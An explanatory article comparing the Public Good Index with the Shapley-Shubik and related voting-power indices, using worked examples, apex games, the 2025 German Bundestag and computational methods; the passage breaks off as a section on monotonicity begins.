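Dan Felsenthal's 2016 index counts only the winning coalitions with the fewest members. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) reports his argument that with fewer partners, each gets a larger share and agreement is easier. In the five-party parliament, the only such coalition is {1,2}, so the small parties score zero, as dummies do. Yet any two of them can give party 1 a majority, which is hard to reconcile with having no power.

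Mascareñas-Pazos and her colleagues extend the index to parties that have already formed alliances. Each alliance first bargains as a bloc, and the smallest winning sets of blocs share the power equally. The members of each bloc then divide its share by a similar rule, based on the smallest groups within the bloc that could complete the majority. If the three 15-seat parties form an alliance, the parliament has blocs of 45, 35 and 20 seats, any two of which have a majority. Each bloc gets one third, so each small party's score rises from zero to one ninth. Mascareñas-Pazos and her colleagues apply the method to voting in the International Monetary Fund as of March 2025 and find that alliances change the distribution of power considerably.

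Aleandri and colleagues also favour small coalitions, but they do not discard large ones. They rank players first by how many minimal winning coalitions of the smallest size they belong to, and use the next size up only to break ties. Party 1 and party 2 tie at first because each belongs to the only coalition of two. Party 1 then ranks higher because it belongs to three coalitions of three and party 2 belongs to none. The small parties come last. Aleandri and colleagues prove that in a weighted game this method never ranks a party below one with fewer votes. Minimal winning coalitions therefore contain enough information to keep parties in order of size, but the PGI loses that information by counting coalitions of different sizes together. However, the method produces only a ranking, so it cannot show how much more powerful party 1 is than party 2.

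All these indices assume that members vote yes or no and that a proposal passes or fails. Kurz's 2021 paper extends the PGI to votes with more than two possible results and several levels of approval, such as yes, abstain and no. It also provides axioms for these cases.

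## Why the Public Good Index moves power from large parties to small ones

In the parliament [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], the three 15-seat parties together have 35 percent of the power on the Shapley-Shubik index and 60 percent on the PGI, while Party 1 falls from 45 percent to 27. The two indices weight the same information differently. The PGI counts only five of the thirteen winning coalitions, but those five determine the other eight, so anyone who has the list can also work out the Shapley-Shubik index from it.

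### Getting the Shapley-Shubik index from the short list

*Power indices and minimal winning coalitions* (Kirsch and Langner, 2008) gives a formula for the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf measures that needs only the minimal winning coalitions. *Power indices expressed in terms of minimal winning coalitions* (Lange and Kóczy) gives a simpler formula that adds and subtracts very simple voting rules.

If a rule has a single minimal winning coalition with s members, each member's Shapley-Shubik index is 1/s. A rule with two minimal winning coalitions, {1,2} and {1,3}, is the sum of the two one-coalition rules minus the rule in which all three parties must agree. The subtraction is needed because the coalition of all three contains both pairs, so the sum gives it a value of 2 instead of 1. Party 1's index is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and party 2's is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Counting orderings gives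 the same values.

With more coalitions on the list, the corrections overlap and need correcting in turn. The general recipe is to take every possible collection of minimal winning coalitions, pool the members of each collection, and share one unit equally among them. The unit is positive if the collection has an odd number of coalitions and negative if it has an even number. In symbols,

Shapley-Shubik index of party i = sum of (−1)^(k−1) / u

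where the sum covers all collections whose pooled members include party i, k is the number of coalitions in the collection, and u is the number of pooled members. Replacing 1/u with 2^(1−u) gives the Banzhaf measure before normalisation.

The five minimal winning coalitions of the five-party parliament make 31 collections. Many of them have the same pooled members, so their units can be combined:

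| Pooled members | Net units | Share of each member |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | +1 | 1/2 |
| {1,3,4}, {1,3,5}, {1,4,5} | +1 each | 1/3 from each |
| {2,3,4,5} | +1 | 1/4 |
| {1,2,3,4}, {1,2,3,5}, {1,2,4,5} | −1 each | −1/4 from each |
| {1,3,4,5} | −2 | −1/2 |
| {1,2,3,4,5} | +1 | 1/5 |

Party 1 gets 1/2 + 1 − 3/4 − 1/2 + 1/5 = 0.45, and party 2 gets 1/2 + 1/4 − 3/4 + 1/5 = 0.20, as before.

The first three rows contain the minimal winning coalitions. Their sum gives each party's Deegan-Packel score before division by the number of coalitions: 1.5 for party 1, 0.75 for party 2 and 0.917 for each small party. The other rows correct for overlaps, removing 70 percent of party 1's score, 73 percent of party 2's and 87 percent of each small party's. The small parties lose most because they are substitutes for one another. Party 1 can win with any two of the three, so their coalitions with it overlap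 heavily. Neither the Deegan-Packel index nor the PGI corrects for overlaps, which is one way to see why both give small parties relatively high scores.

Lange and Kóczy think that an acceptable index should depend only on the minimal winning coalitions, and both the PGI and the Shapley-Shubik index do. The PGI uses only the number of these coalitions that each party belongs to. Holler's conclusion that it uses all the information about the game therefore does not follow from the fact that the list of coalitions fully represents the game. In [4; 2, 2, 1, 1], the minimal winning coalitions are {1,2}, {1,3,4} and {2,3,4}. Each party belongs to two of them, so all four have a PGI of one quarter, as they would in [3; 1, 1, 1, 1], where their positions are equal. The Shapley-Shubik index is also one quarter for each party in the second parliament, but in the first it is one third for each larger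 party and one sixth for each smaller one.

### Spare votes and critical parties

A party is critical to a winning coalition if it has more seats than the coalition has spare votes (votes above the quota). The coalition {1,2,3} has 70 seats and needs 51, so it has 19 spare votes. Parties 1 and 2, with 35 and 20 seats, are critical, but party 3, with 15, is not. The coalition {1,3,4,5} has 29 spare votes, so only party 1 is critical.

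The critical members of a coalition are therefore always its heaviest ones, and as a coalition grows, the small parties stop being critical first. The five parties have 11, 5, 3, 3 and 3 swings, and 10 of these 25 swings occur in coalitions with surplus members. Party 1 has seven of those ten and party 2 has three, so the small parties lose no swings when the PGI ignores these coalitions.

We can separate how much of party 1's fall comes from ignoring these coalitions and how much comes from the weights on the rest. Kurz suggests applying weights based on coalition size, like those of the Shapley-Shubik index, to other types of coalition. Applying them to the minimal winning coalitions leaves 18 pivotal orderings for party 1, 12 for party 2 and 14 for each small party, so party 1's share is exactly 25 percent.

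The table adds two other ways of weighting swings. The first gives each critical member of a coalition a full point. The second splits one point equally among the critical members, which produces the Johnston index when applied to all winning coalitions and the Deegan-Packel index when applied to minimal ones. Each cell shows the percentage scores of party 1 and one 15-seat party, in that order.

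| Weight on swings | All winning coalitions | Minimal winning coalitions only |
|---|---|---|
| By number of orderings | 45 and 11.7 (Shapley-Shubik) | 25 and 19.4 |
| One point per critical member | 44 and 12 (normalised Banzhaf) | 26.7 and 20 (PGI) |
| One point split equally | 58.3 and 7.6 (Johnston) | 30 and 18.3 (Deegan-Packel) |

Party 1's share is 17 to 28 percentage points lower in the right column than in the left, depending on the row. Within the right column, the choice of weights changes its share by at most 5 percentage points. Dropping the coalitions with surplus members therefore explains nearly all of the gap here. The last 3.3 percentage points, between the Deegan-Packel index and the PGI, come from giving every member of a coalition a full point instead of splitting one point among them. This lowers party 1's share because party 1 can win with few partners, while a coalition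 against it needs four members and so adds four points to the total.

The pattern is similar in a larger body. Lange and Kóczy use a council of eight parties, [10; 4, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], to show that their formula is manageable. It has 21 minimal winning coalitions and therefore more than two million collections, but only 11 kinds of pooled membership. They find a Shapley-Shubik index of 2/7 for each four-vote party, 5/42 for the two-vote party and 13/210 for each one-vote party. Counting memberships in the 21 coalitions gives 16 for each four-vote party, 11 for the two-vote party and 12 for each one-vote party, 103 in all. In percent:

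| Party | Share of votes | Shapley-Shubik | Normalised Banzhaf | Deegan-Packel | PGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each four-vote party | 26.7 | 28.6 | 29.9 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Two-vote party | 13.3 | 11.9 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 10.7 |
| Each one-vote party | 6.7 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 11.1 | 11.7 |

The five smallest parties together have a third of the votes. Their combined power is 31 percent on the Shapley-Shubik index and 58 percent on the PGI. Again, most of the large parties' loss appears between the Shapley-Shubik and Deegan-Packel columns. Whether a middle-sized party gains or loses power can depend on which index the PGI is compared with. The two-vote party scores lower on the PGI than on the Shapley-Shubik index but higher than on the normalised Banzhaf index.

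### Widgrén's identity

The economist Mika Widgrén turned this comparison into an equation. Widgrén (2002), in *On the Probabilistic Relationship between the Public Good Index and the Normalized Banzhaf Index*, splits a party's normalised Banzhaf index into a part that depends on its PGI and a remainder:

Banzhaf = (1 − π) × PGI + π × ε

Holler (2011), in *Pathology or Revelation?*, restates it by counting each party's swings, both in total and in coalitions with surplus members. Here π is the fraction of all parties' swings that occur in such coalitions, and ε is the party's share of those swings.

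The proof is short. Each of a party's swings occurs either in a minimal winning coalition or in one with surplus members. Adding the two numbers and dividing by the total number of swings gives the equation. In the five-party parliament, π is 10/25, or 0.4, and ε is 0.7 for party 1, 0.3 for party 2 and zero for the others:

- Party 1: 0.6 × 4/15 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.16 + 0.28 = 0.44
- Party 2: 0.6 × 2/15 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20
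- Each 15-seat party: 0.6 × 3/15 + 0 = 0.12

The equation holds only if π and ε are calculated from swings. Holler and Napel describe π as a share of coalitions, and Holler's 2019 article does much the same. Twelve coalitions in the example have a critical member, and seven of them are not minimal, so π would be 7/12 on that reading. Party 1 belongs to all seven, so its ε would be 1 if ε also counted coalitions. The equation would then give Party 1 69 percent instead of 44.

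Rearranging it shows what drives the gap:

Banzhaf − PGI = π × (ε − PGI)

A party scores lower on the PGI than on the normalised Banzhaf index exactly when its share of the swings in surplus coalitions is larger than its PGI. The indices can agree even when π is large. In Kurz's example, a family of two parents and two children can take a trip only if at least one person from each generation votes for it. A third of the swings occur in coalitions of three, but each person has a quarter of those swings and a quarter of the memberships in minimal winning coalitions, so the two indices agree.

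Widgrén interprets the remainder, π × ε, as a special type of luck. Holler and Napel connect this with the political theorist Brian Barry's distinction between having power and being lucky enough to get what one wants anyway. They suggest that the normalised Banzhaf index is appropriate where institutions let larger coalitions form and still produce the policies their members want.

The word "luck" doesn't quite fit party 1's position in {1,3,4,5}. If party 1 leaves, the other three have 45 seats and the bill fails. Party 1 may be lucky that all three small parties joined, but its ability to stop the bill is not luck. Calling the remainder luck depends on Holler's view that only minimal winning coalitions result from power, but the equation holds even if one rejects that view.

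### What the lightest party gains

The rule about spare votes implies that the lightest party has no swings in coalitions with surplus members. If the lightest party is critical to a coalition, the coalition has fewer spare votes than that party has votes. Every other member has at least as many votes, so every other member is critical too, and the coalition is minimal.

For the lightest party, ε in Widgrén's equation is zero, so its normalised Banzhaf index equals (1 − π) × PGI. Its PGI is therefore never below its Banzhaf index, and is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − π) whenever the party has any power and some swings occur in surplus coalitions. In the five-party parliament, this factor is 25/15, and the small parties' scores rise from 12 to 20 percent. In the eight-party council, all 12 swings of a one-vote party are in minimal winning coalitions, and its score rises by a factor of 194/103.

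If the lightest party is a dummy, it scores zero on both indices, and we can delete it and apply the argument to the lightest party that has some power. Deleting a dummy doesn't change either index for the other parties. Each remaining party has half as many swings as before, so its share of all swings stays the same. The minimal winning coalitions also stay the same, because none of them contains a dummy.

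This proof does not cover the Shapley-Shubik index, because that index gives some swings more weight than others. The lightest party can score lower on the PGI than on the Shapley-Shubik index. In the game [11; 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1], a coalition needs 11 of the 16 votes to win. The largest party wins with any three of the two-vote parties, which makes ten minimal winning coalitions of four members. The only other minimal winning coalition consists of everyone except the largest party. The one-vote party belongs only to that coalition, so it holds 1 of the 46 memberships, which gives it a PGI of 2.2 percent. It is pivotal when the five two-vote parties come before it and the largest party comes after it. This happens in 120 of the 5,040 orderings, so its Shapley-Shubik index is 2.4 percent.

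This happens because the many middle-sized coalitions increase the total number of memberships, and because the party's only swing comes near the end of the queue, where the Shapley-Shubik weights are high. The party scores 1/97, or 1.0 percent, on the normalised Banzhaf index, which is below its PGI, as the proof requires. Moving from the Shapley-Shubik index to the PGI usually, but not always, helps the smallest parties.

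### A ceiling of one half

At the other end of the scale, the PGI has a limit on how much power a large party can have. Kurz proves that a party's PGI is at most 1/2 unless the party is a dictator, meaning that it can win alone and all the others are dummies. There are two cases:

- If the party cannot win alone, every minimal winning coalition it belongs to has at least one other member. The others therefore have at least one membership for each of its own.
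- If the party can win alone, its only minimal winning coalition consists of itself, so its count is 1. Since it is not a dictator, the others can also win without it, which gives them at least one membership.

The Deegan-Packel index has the same maximum for the same reasons. The maximum on the Shapley-Shubik index is (n − 1)/n, which approaches 100 percent as the number of parties, n, grows.

A single rule can illustrate both limits. Suppose one shareholder owns 50 of a company's 100 shares, fifty others own one share each, and a decision needs 51 shares to pass. The large shareholder must then agree to every decision, and it needs the support of only one other. It is pivotal in every ordering except those in which it comes first, so its Shapley-Shubik index is 50/51, or 98 percent. The fifty minimal winning coalitions each consist of the large shareholder and one other, so it holds 50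 of the 100 memberships and its Public Good Index is 50 percent.

Each small shareholder has a PGI of 1 percent, so in this company the PGI matches the shares exactly. This is probably not a point in its favour. Fifty small shareholders are competing to be the large shareholder's one partner, and the large shareholder can turn to another if one of them asks for too much. The PGI cannot reflect this competition, because it always gives a partner in a pair as much credit as the party that chose it.

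The party's score can also be far below the ceiling. The five-party rule that gives one party 80 percent on the Shapley-Shubik index has only two minimal winning coalitions, {1} and {2,3,4,5}. Every party belongs to exactly one of them, so all five have a PGI of 20 percent. Ordinary majority voting rules out this case, because party 1 and the other four parties could both win at once, but the example shows how little a party gains on the PGI from not needing partners.

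In Kurz's view, the absence of PGI scores between 50 and 100 percent disqualifies the index for applications that need to distinguish between different degrees of dominance. Someone designing a voting rule might want one member to have 75 percent of the power and another to have 25, but no rule comes close to this on the PGI. On the Shapley-Shubik index, if there are enough members, some rule brings the largest member's score as close as one likes to any value in this gap. The nucleolus has the same gap as the PGI, so the gap is not peculiar to counting memberships. In his comment on the PGI, Kurz leaves the matter open, asking whether such a sharp divide between complete control and half the power ever appears in practice.

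The one-party advantage on the Shapley-Shubik index should not be mistaken for closeness to seat shares. In [51; 50, 49, 1], party 1 needs one partner and can choose either, while parties 2 and 3 together have 50 seats and fall one short. The minimal winning coalitions are {1,2} and {1,3}:

| Party | Seats (percent) | Shapley-Shubik | PGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 50 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Party 2 | 49 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
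| Party 3 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 |

Both indices give the one-seat party far more than 1 percent of the power, the same share as a party with 49 times as many seats. The PGI favours small parties compared with the Shapley-Shubik index, but neither index assigns power in proportion to seats.

### Apex games

The difference is clearest in apex games. One large party, the apex, wins with any one small party, and the small parties can win without it only if all of them unite. With n parties, the smallest whole-number weights are n − 2 for the apex and 1 for each of the others, with a quota of n − 1. A nine-seat parliament split 4-3-1-1 or 4-2-2-1 is an apex game with four parties.

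The minimal winning coalitions are the n − 1 pairs made up of the apex and one small party, plus the coalition of all n − 1 small parties. The apex belongs to n − 1 of them. Each small party belongs to two, so together the small parties have 2(n − 1) memberships. The apex therefore has a PGI of

(n − 1) / 3(n − 1) = 1/3

however many parties there are. Each small party's PGI is 2/(3(n − 1)).

For the Shapley-Shubik index, the apex is pivotal in every ordering except those in which it comes first or last. In first place it has no partner yet, and in last place the small parties have already won. Its index is therefore (n − 2)/n, which leaves 2/n for the small parties to share. In percent, the apex scores as follows:

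| Number of parties | Shapley-Shubik | Normalised Banzhaf | Deegan-Packel | PGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 37.5 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 60 | 63.6 | 40 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 80 | 96.6 | 45 | 33.3 |

With three parties, this game is the familiar [51; 45, 35, 20], where all positions are equal. Each further small party gives the apex another possible partner and makes it harder for the rest to unite against it. Both changes should strengthen the apex, and they do on every index except the PGI. On the PGI, a new small party adds one pair, which gives the apex and the newcomer a point each. The newcomer gets a second point for joining the coalition against the apex, so the apex gets one of the three new points and its share stays at one third.

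Giving each coalition member full credit, rather than a share, matters more here than in the five-party parliament. The apex's Deegan-Packel index rises towards one half as the number of parties grows. With ten parties, the apex's PGI is 47 percentage points below its Shapley-Shubik index. The difference between the Deegan-Packel index and the PGI accounts for 12 of those points, and ignoring surplus coalitions accounts for the other 35.

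Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz used apex games to study which coalitions are stable. *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (2024) also examines these games, using a measure of whether the members of a group mainly cooperate or compete. The measure is exactly zero, a perfect balance, for every apex-game coalition of two or more parties. This is plausible for the small parties because they compete to join the apex party in a majority, but the only majority without it needs all of them. The PGI gives each small party one point for each of these two roles. The roles also count equally in the Shapley-Shubik index, but with ten parties they give each small party only 2.2 percent of the power, compared with 7.4 percent on the PGI.

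### When the indices agree

The Shapley-Shubik index and the PGI give the same scores whenever all parties that are not dummies are interchangeable, because each of those parties must then get an equal share. This covers the three-party parliament, any body of equal members, any rule that requires unanimity, and a dictatorship, where the dictator scores 1 on both indices.

Holler attributes the agreement between the PGI and the normalised Banzhaf index in these cases to π being zero. This is right for equal members but not for a dictator with dummies. A dictator with two dummies has four swings, three of them in coalitions with a surplus member, so π is 3/4. The indices still agree because the dictator has all the swings, both in coalitions with a surplus member and in the one without.

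The indices agree on the order of the parties more often than on their scores. Freixas and Kurz show that if all minimal winning coalitions in a weighted game have the same number of members, the PGI ranks the parties in the same order as the Shapley-Shubik, Banzhaf and Deegan-Packel indices. The PGI and the Deegan-Packel index then also give identical scores, because the Deegan-Packel index splits one point equally among the members of each minimal winning coalition, and coalitions of the same size give each member the same share. The Shapley-Shubik scores can still differ from the PGI scores, as in [51; 50, 49, 1], where both minimal winning coalitions have two members.

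Such games become a tiny share of all weighted games as the number of voters grows. With nine voters, Freixas and Kurz count 20,079 of them among about 993 million weighted games, or roughly one in 50,000. A parliament with one party much larger than the rest will rarely qualify, because a majority without that party usually needs more parties than a majority with it.

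## Computing both indices for the German Bundestag elected in 2025

Germany's federal parliament, the Bundestag, has 630 members, so an absolute majority is 316 votes. The Federal Returning Officer's *2025 Bundestag election* (2025) gives the official seats: 164 for the conservative CDU, 152 for the far-right AfD, 120 for the Social Democratic SPD, 85 for the Greens, 64 for the Left, 44 for the CSU and 1 for the SSW, which represents national minorities. The CSU is the CDU's Bavarian sister party and sits with it in one parliamentary group, so the two usually count as a single party with 208 seats. The weighted game is

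[316; 208, 152, 120, 85, 64, 1]

A recent electoral reform set the Bundestag's size at 630 seats. In *A Note on the Size Reduction Reform in the German Parliament*, Duman and Haake (2026) find that the reform did not change the winning coalitions, so the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices also stayed the same. The PGI must be unchanged too, because it depends on the same coalitions.

### Finding the minimal winning coalitions

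Six parties can form 63 coalitions. To check whether a winning coalition is minimal, it is enough to remove the member with the fewest seats. If the remaining members still win, the coalition has a surplus member. If they lose, the coalition is minimal, because it would also lose without any other member.

No party wins alone, and the only pairs that reach 316 seats are the CDU/CSU with the AfD and the CDU/CSU with the SPD. Any larger coalition that contains one of these pairs has a surplus member. Among the other coalitions of three, the AfD, Greens and Left fall short with 301 seats, as do the SPD, Greens and Left with 269, while three coalitions win and pass the test. The last two rows of the table show coalitions that fail it.

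| Coalition | Seats | Seats without the lightest member | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU, AfD | 360 | 208 | Yes |
| CDU/CSU, SPD | 328 | 208 | Yes |
| CDU/CSU, Greens, Left | 357 | 293 | Yes |
| AfD, SPD, Greens | 357 | 272 | Yes |
| AfD, SPD, Left | 336 | 272 | Yes |
| CDU/CSU, SPD, Greens | 413 | 328 | No |
| AfD, SPD, Greens, Left | 421 | 357 | No |

The SSW could tip a vote only if some of the other parties had exactly 315 seats between them. Their largest losing coalition has 301, so the SSW is a dummy.

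The smallest whole-number weights for this parliament are [5; 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0]. The AfD and the SPD therefore have the same voting power, although they are 32 seats apart. The Greens and the Left also have the same power as each other.

### The two sets of scores

The five coalitions have 13 memberships, three each for the CDU/CSU, the AfD and the SPD and two each for the Greens and the Left. For the Shapley-Shubik index we can leave out the SSW and use the 120 orderings of the other five parties. The CDU/CSU has two swings when one party is already in the coalition, six when two are and two when three are. Each swing accounts for 6, 4 or 6 orderings respectively, so the CDU/CSU is pivotal in 12 + 24 + 12 = 48 orderings. The AfD and the SPD each have one, four and one swings in the same three cases, so each is pivotal in 28 orderings. The Greens and the Left each have two swings, both when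 two parties are already in the coalition, so each is pivotal in 8 orderings.

| Party | Seat share (percent) | Minimal winning coalitions | PGI (percent) | Pivotal orderings | Shapley-Shubik (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 33.0 | 3 | 23.1 | 48 | 40.0 |
| AfD | 24.1 | 3 | 23.1 | 28 | 23.3 |
| SPD | 19.0 | 3 | 23.1 | 28 | 23.3 |
| Greens | 13.5 | 2 | 15.4 | 8 | 6.7 |
| Left | 10.2 | 2 | 15.4 | 8 | 6.7 |
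| SSW | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest difference is for the CDU/CSU, which scores 17 percentage points higher on the Shapley-Shubik index than on the PGI. It can reach a majority with either the AfD or the SPD alone, but those two cannot reach one together. The PGI does not reflect this advantage because each of the three parties belongs to three minimal winning coalitions. Of the CDU/CSU's 48 pivotal orderings, 32 come from coalitions with surplus members, compared with 14 of 28 each for the AfD and the SPD. The Greens and the Left have no such orderings, and each scores more than twice as high on the PGI as on the Shapley-Shubik index.

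Overall, the two indices are about equally far from the seat shares. The differences between scores and seat shares add up to 22.5 percentage points for the Shapley-Shubik index and 22.3 for the PGI.

### How easily the list changes

The AfD group has lost at least one member since the election. It expelled Jan Wenzel Schmidt, who now sits without a group and has challenged the decision before the Federal Constitutional Court (Rath 2026, *Fraktionsausschluss vor Gericht*). This does not affect the scores. The AfD's narrowest majority, with the SPD and the Left, has 20 seats to spare, so 20 AfD members could leave without changing which groups can form a majority. The Bundestag's table of group sizes shows net losses of only five and six AfD members in the two previous terms.

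The BSW, a party that split from the Left, won 4.981 percent of the vote and missed the 5 percent threshold by 9,529 votes. According to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, the party blames counting errors and believes it should have 35 seats, which would have deprived the governing coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD of its majority. On October 20, 2026, the Constitutional Court dismissed the party's complaint as inadmissible.

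If the BSW had 35 seats and the other parties lost those seats roughly in proportion to their size, the CDU/CSU would have about 197, the AfD 143, the SPD 113, the Greens 80 and the Left 61. The SPD would belong to five of the eight minimal winning coalitions and the AfD to four, so the SPD would have a PGI of 20.8 percent and the AfD 16.7, despite the AfD's 30 extra seats. On the Shapley-Shubik index, the AfD would have 26.7 percent and the SPD 16.7.

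The scores also depend on the choice to treat the CDU and the CSU as one player. If they were counted separately, their combined PGI would rise from 23.1 to 32.1 percent, and the SPD would have the highest PGI of any party, at 21.4 percent. But the combined Shapley-Shubik score of the CDU and the CSU would fall from 40 to 36.7 percent.

### When nobody will work with the AfD

Both indices treat every coalition as possible, but two of the five minimal winning coalitions include both the AfD and the SPD, and no one expects either coalition to govern. After the election, the political foundation FES noted that the only two-party alternative to a coalition of the CDU/CSU and SPD was one of the CDU/CSU and AfD, which the CDU/CSU had ruled out.

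Suppose that all other parties refuse to work with the AfD. Its members keep their seats and can vote no, so the others still need 316 votes from their own 478. Only two minimal winning coalitions remain: the CDU/CSU with the SPD, and the CDU/CSU with the Greens and the Left. The CDU/CSU belongs to both and each of its three possible partners to one, so the PGI is (2, 1, 1, 1)/5. Counting the 24 orderings of these four parties gives a Shapley-Shubik index of (7, 3, 1, 1)/12. In percent:

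| Party | Shapley-Shubik, all partners allowed | Shapley-Shubik, AfD excluded | PGI, all partners allowed | PGI, AfD excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 40.0 | 58.3 | 23.1 | 40.0 |
| AfD | 23.3 | 0 | 23.1 | 0 |
| SPD | 23.3 | 25.0 | 23.1 | 20.0 |
| Greens | 6.7 | 8.3 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| Left | 6.7 | 8.3 | 15.4 | 20.0 |

If any parties can form a coalition, switching from one index to the other shifts 17 percentage points of power between parties. Excluding the AfD from coalitions shifts 23 points on the Shapley-Shubik index and 26 on the PGI. The CDU/CSU gains most because no majority is possible without it once the AfD is excluded. The SPD gains slightly on the Shapley-Shubik index but loses on the PGI, because two of its three minimal winning coalitions include the AfD.

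The two indices agree if the CDU/CSU also rules out the Left. Its coalition with the SPD is then the only one remaining, and both indices give each of these two parties 50 percent. The indices also agree for constitutional amendments, which need two thirds of the members, or 420 votes. The CDU/CSU, SPD and Greens together have only 413, so without the AfD an amendment needs the Left as well. Each of the four parties therefore has a veto and 25 percent of the power on both indices.

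Both indices also depend heavily on what the excluded party does. If the AfD abstained on an ordinary bill, which needs only more yes votes than no votes, 240 of the other 478 members would be enough to pass it. The CDU/CSU could then win with any one of the SPD, the Greens and the Left, and those three could win together. This is an apex game with four parties, in which the CDU/CSU has 50 percent on the Shapley-Shubik index and a third on the PGI.

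### Hiller's work on excluded coalitions

The economist Tobias Hiller has studied such refusals in several articles on German parliaments. Hiller (2016), in *Excluded coalitions and the distribution of power in parliaments*, introduced a version of the Shapley-Shubik index in which a pivotal party gets credit for an ordering only if the coalition it completes contains no two parties that refuse to work together. Hiller (2023), in *Measuring the Difficulties in Forming a Coalition Government*, also uses a version of the PGI that counts only the permitted minimal winning coalitions but still divides by the memberships in all minimal winning coalitions.

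The scores in both versions can add up to less than one, and Hiller interprets the shortfall as difficulty in forming a government. With the AfD excluded in the 2025 Bundestag, the Shapley-Shubik version gives (24, 14, 4, 4)/120 for the CDU/CSU, SPD, Greens and Left, and the PGI version gives (2, 1, 1, 1)/13. Both totals are about 38 percent. Recalculating the indices for four parties, as in the table above, does not show this shortfall because the scores always add up to 100 percent.

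In the Shapley-Shubik version, however, if the one-seat SSW were the only party the others refused to work with, the others' scores would add up to half their previous total, because the SSW comes before the pivotal party in half of all orderings. This is odd because the SSW is a dummy, meaning that it cannot affect any majority. The PGI version does not have this problem, since no minimal winning coalition contains a dummy.

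Hiller describes a whole parliament with one number by squaring the parties' scores and adding them up, as economists do with market shares to measure concentration. He takes a low number to mean that a majority is hard to form. For the Reichstag of the Weimar Republic, he assumes that the Nazi party refused all partners and that the Communists refused all but the USPD, a left-wing party that had split from the Social Democrats. Both versions of the number are then zero after the two elections of 1932, when no majority was possible without the Nazis or the Communists. If he ignores the refusals, the number rises towards the end of the republic, as though governing had become easier. In the Bundestag, the number is low after the elections of 2017 and 2021, partly because the AfD had entered parliament and the other parties would not govern with it.

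The Weimar example makes a good case for including refusals, but the analyst has to decide which ones to include. *Coalition Statements and the Distribution of Power in German Government Coalitions* (Hiller 2014) works through seven scenarios of what the parties had ruled out before the elections of 1990 to 2009. Refusals can also end, and Hiller acknowledges that the Nazi party did enter a coalition in 1933. His method allows only full cooperation or none, although parties can be reluctant partners without refusing outright. Hochschule Rhein-Waal's *Power index research* describes an alternative for German parliaments that weights power by how close the parties are ideologically.

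### Larger bodies

The number of coalitions doubles with each additional party. The coalitions of six parties are easy to check by hand, and a computer can list the roughly one million coalitions of 20 parties. But the 100 shareholders of a company can form more than 10³⁰ coalitions, which is too many to list. Listing only the minimal winning coalitions does not solve this problem, because 20 equal parties already have 167,960 of them when 11 must agree.

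Dynamic programming avoids listing every coalition by counting those with the same total weight together. To compute one party's Shapley-Shubik index, the program keeps a table of how many sets of the other parties have each combination of size and total weight. It starts with the empty set and adds the other parties one at a time. Adding a party of weight x to each set already counted gives a new set with one more member and x more votes. Once the table is complete, the party whose index is being computed has a swing for each set that is below the quota but reaches it when that party joins.

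With the weights [5; 3, 2, 2, 1, 1], the CDU/CSU weighs 3 and the other parties weigh 2, 2, 1 and 1. A set of other parties gives the CDU/CSU a swing if its total weight is 2, 3 or 4. The table contains two such sets with one member, six with two and two with three, which are the ten swings found earlier. For 100 shareholders with 1,000 votes between them and a simple majority, the table has only about 50,000 entries.

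The procedure for the PGI is slightly different and uses the test of removing the lightest member. The program adds the parties from heaviest to lightest. Before adding each party, it counts the sets of heavier parties that lose alone but win with that party. Each of these sets forms a minimal winning coalition with that party as its lightest member. In the Bundestag, the AfD, the SPD and the Greens each complete one coalition and the Left completes two, for a total of five. Running the program again without the CDU/CSU, but with the same quota, gives two coalitions. The CDU/CSU therefore belongs to the other three.

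These methods work well when the weights are fairly small whole numbers. With very large weights the table becomes too big, but one can still estimate the Shapley-Shubik index by drawing orderings at random and counting how often each party is pivotal. With 10,000 orderings, the standard error is at most half a percentage point.

Free software can compute both indices. EPIC, a C++ package by Jochen Staudacher and colleagues, computes the Shapley-Shubik index, the PGI and several others by dynamic programming. CoopGame, a package for the statistics language R, also computes both but works from the full list of coalitions, so it is better suited to small parliaments. Dennis Leech has published programs for the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices on a University of Warwick website.

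Accounting for parties that refuse to work together takes extra steps, because a table of sizes and weights does not record which parties are in each set. If all the others refuse to work with a party, the program can leave it out and keep the quota the same. If only the CDU/CSU and the Left refuse each other, the program can count the coalitions without the CDU/CSU, add those without the Left, and subtract those with neither, which it would otherwise count twice.

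## Why a larger party can score below a smaller one

In the parliament [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], party 2 has a PGI of 13.3 percent, while each 15-seat party has 20 percent, because party 2 belongs to two minimal winning coalitions and each 15-seat party belongs to three. Party 3, for example, belongs to {1,3,4} and {1,3,5}. If party 2 replaces party 3 in either coalition, the third member becomes surplus, because parties 1 and 2 already have 55 seats. Both coalitions therefore reduce to {1,2}, which counts only once for party 2. The remaining minimal winning coalitions are {2,3,4,5}, which includes both parties 2 and 3, and {1,4,5}, which includes neither.

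Party 2 scores less because it needs fewer partners. Freixas and Kurz construct parliaments in which this effect is far stronger. One of them has ten parties and 32 seats:

[17; 9, 8, 8, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]

The largest party, with nine seats, wins with either of the eight-seat parties, so it belongs to two minimal winning coalitions. The two eight-seat parties have 16 seats together, one short of a majority, and any of the seven one-seat parties can supply the missing seat. Each eight-seat party therefore belongs to eight minimal winning coalitions, seven with the other eight-seat party and one with the largest party. The PGI is 8 percent for the nine-seat party and 32 percent for each eight-seat party. The normalised Banzhaf index is 33.2 percent for the nine-seat party and 32.9 percent for each eight-seat party.

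### Local monotonicity and three related requirements

An index is locally monotonic if a party with more votes never gets a lower score than a party with fewer. Holler and Napel, in *Monotonicity of Power and Power Measures*, discuss three other requirements in the same spirit:

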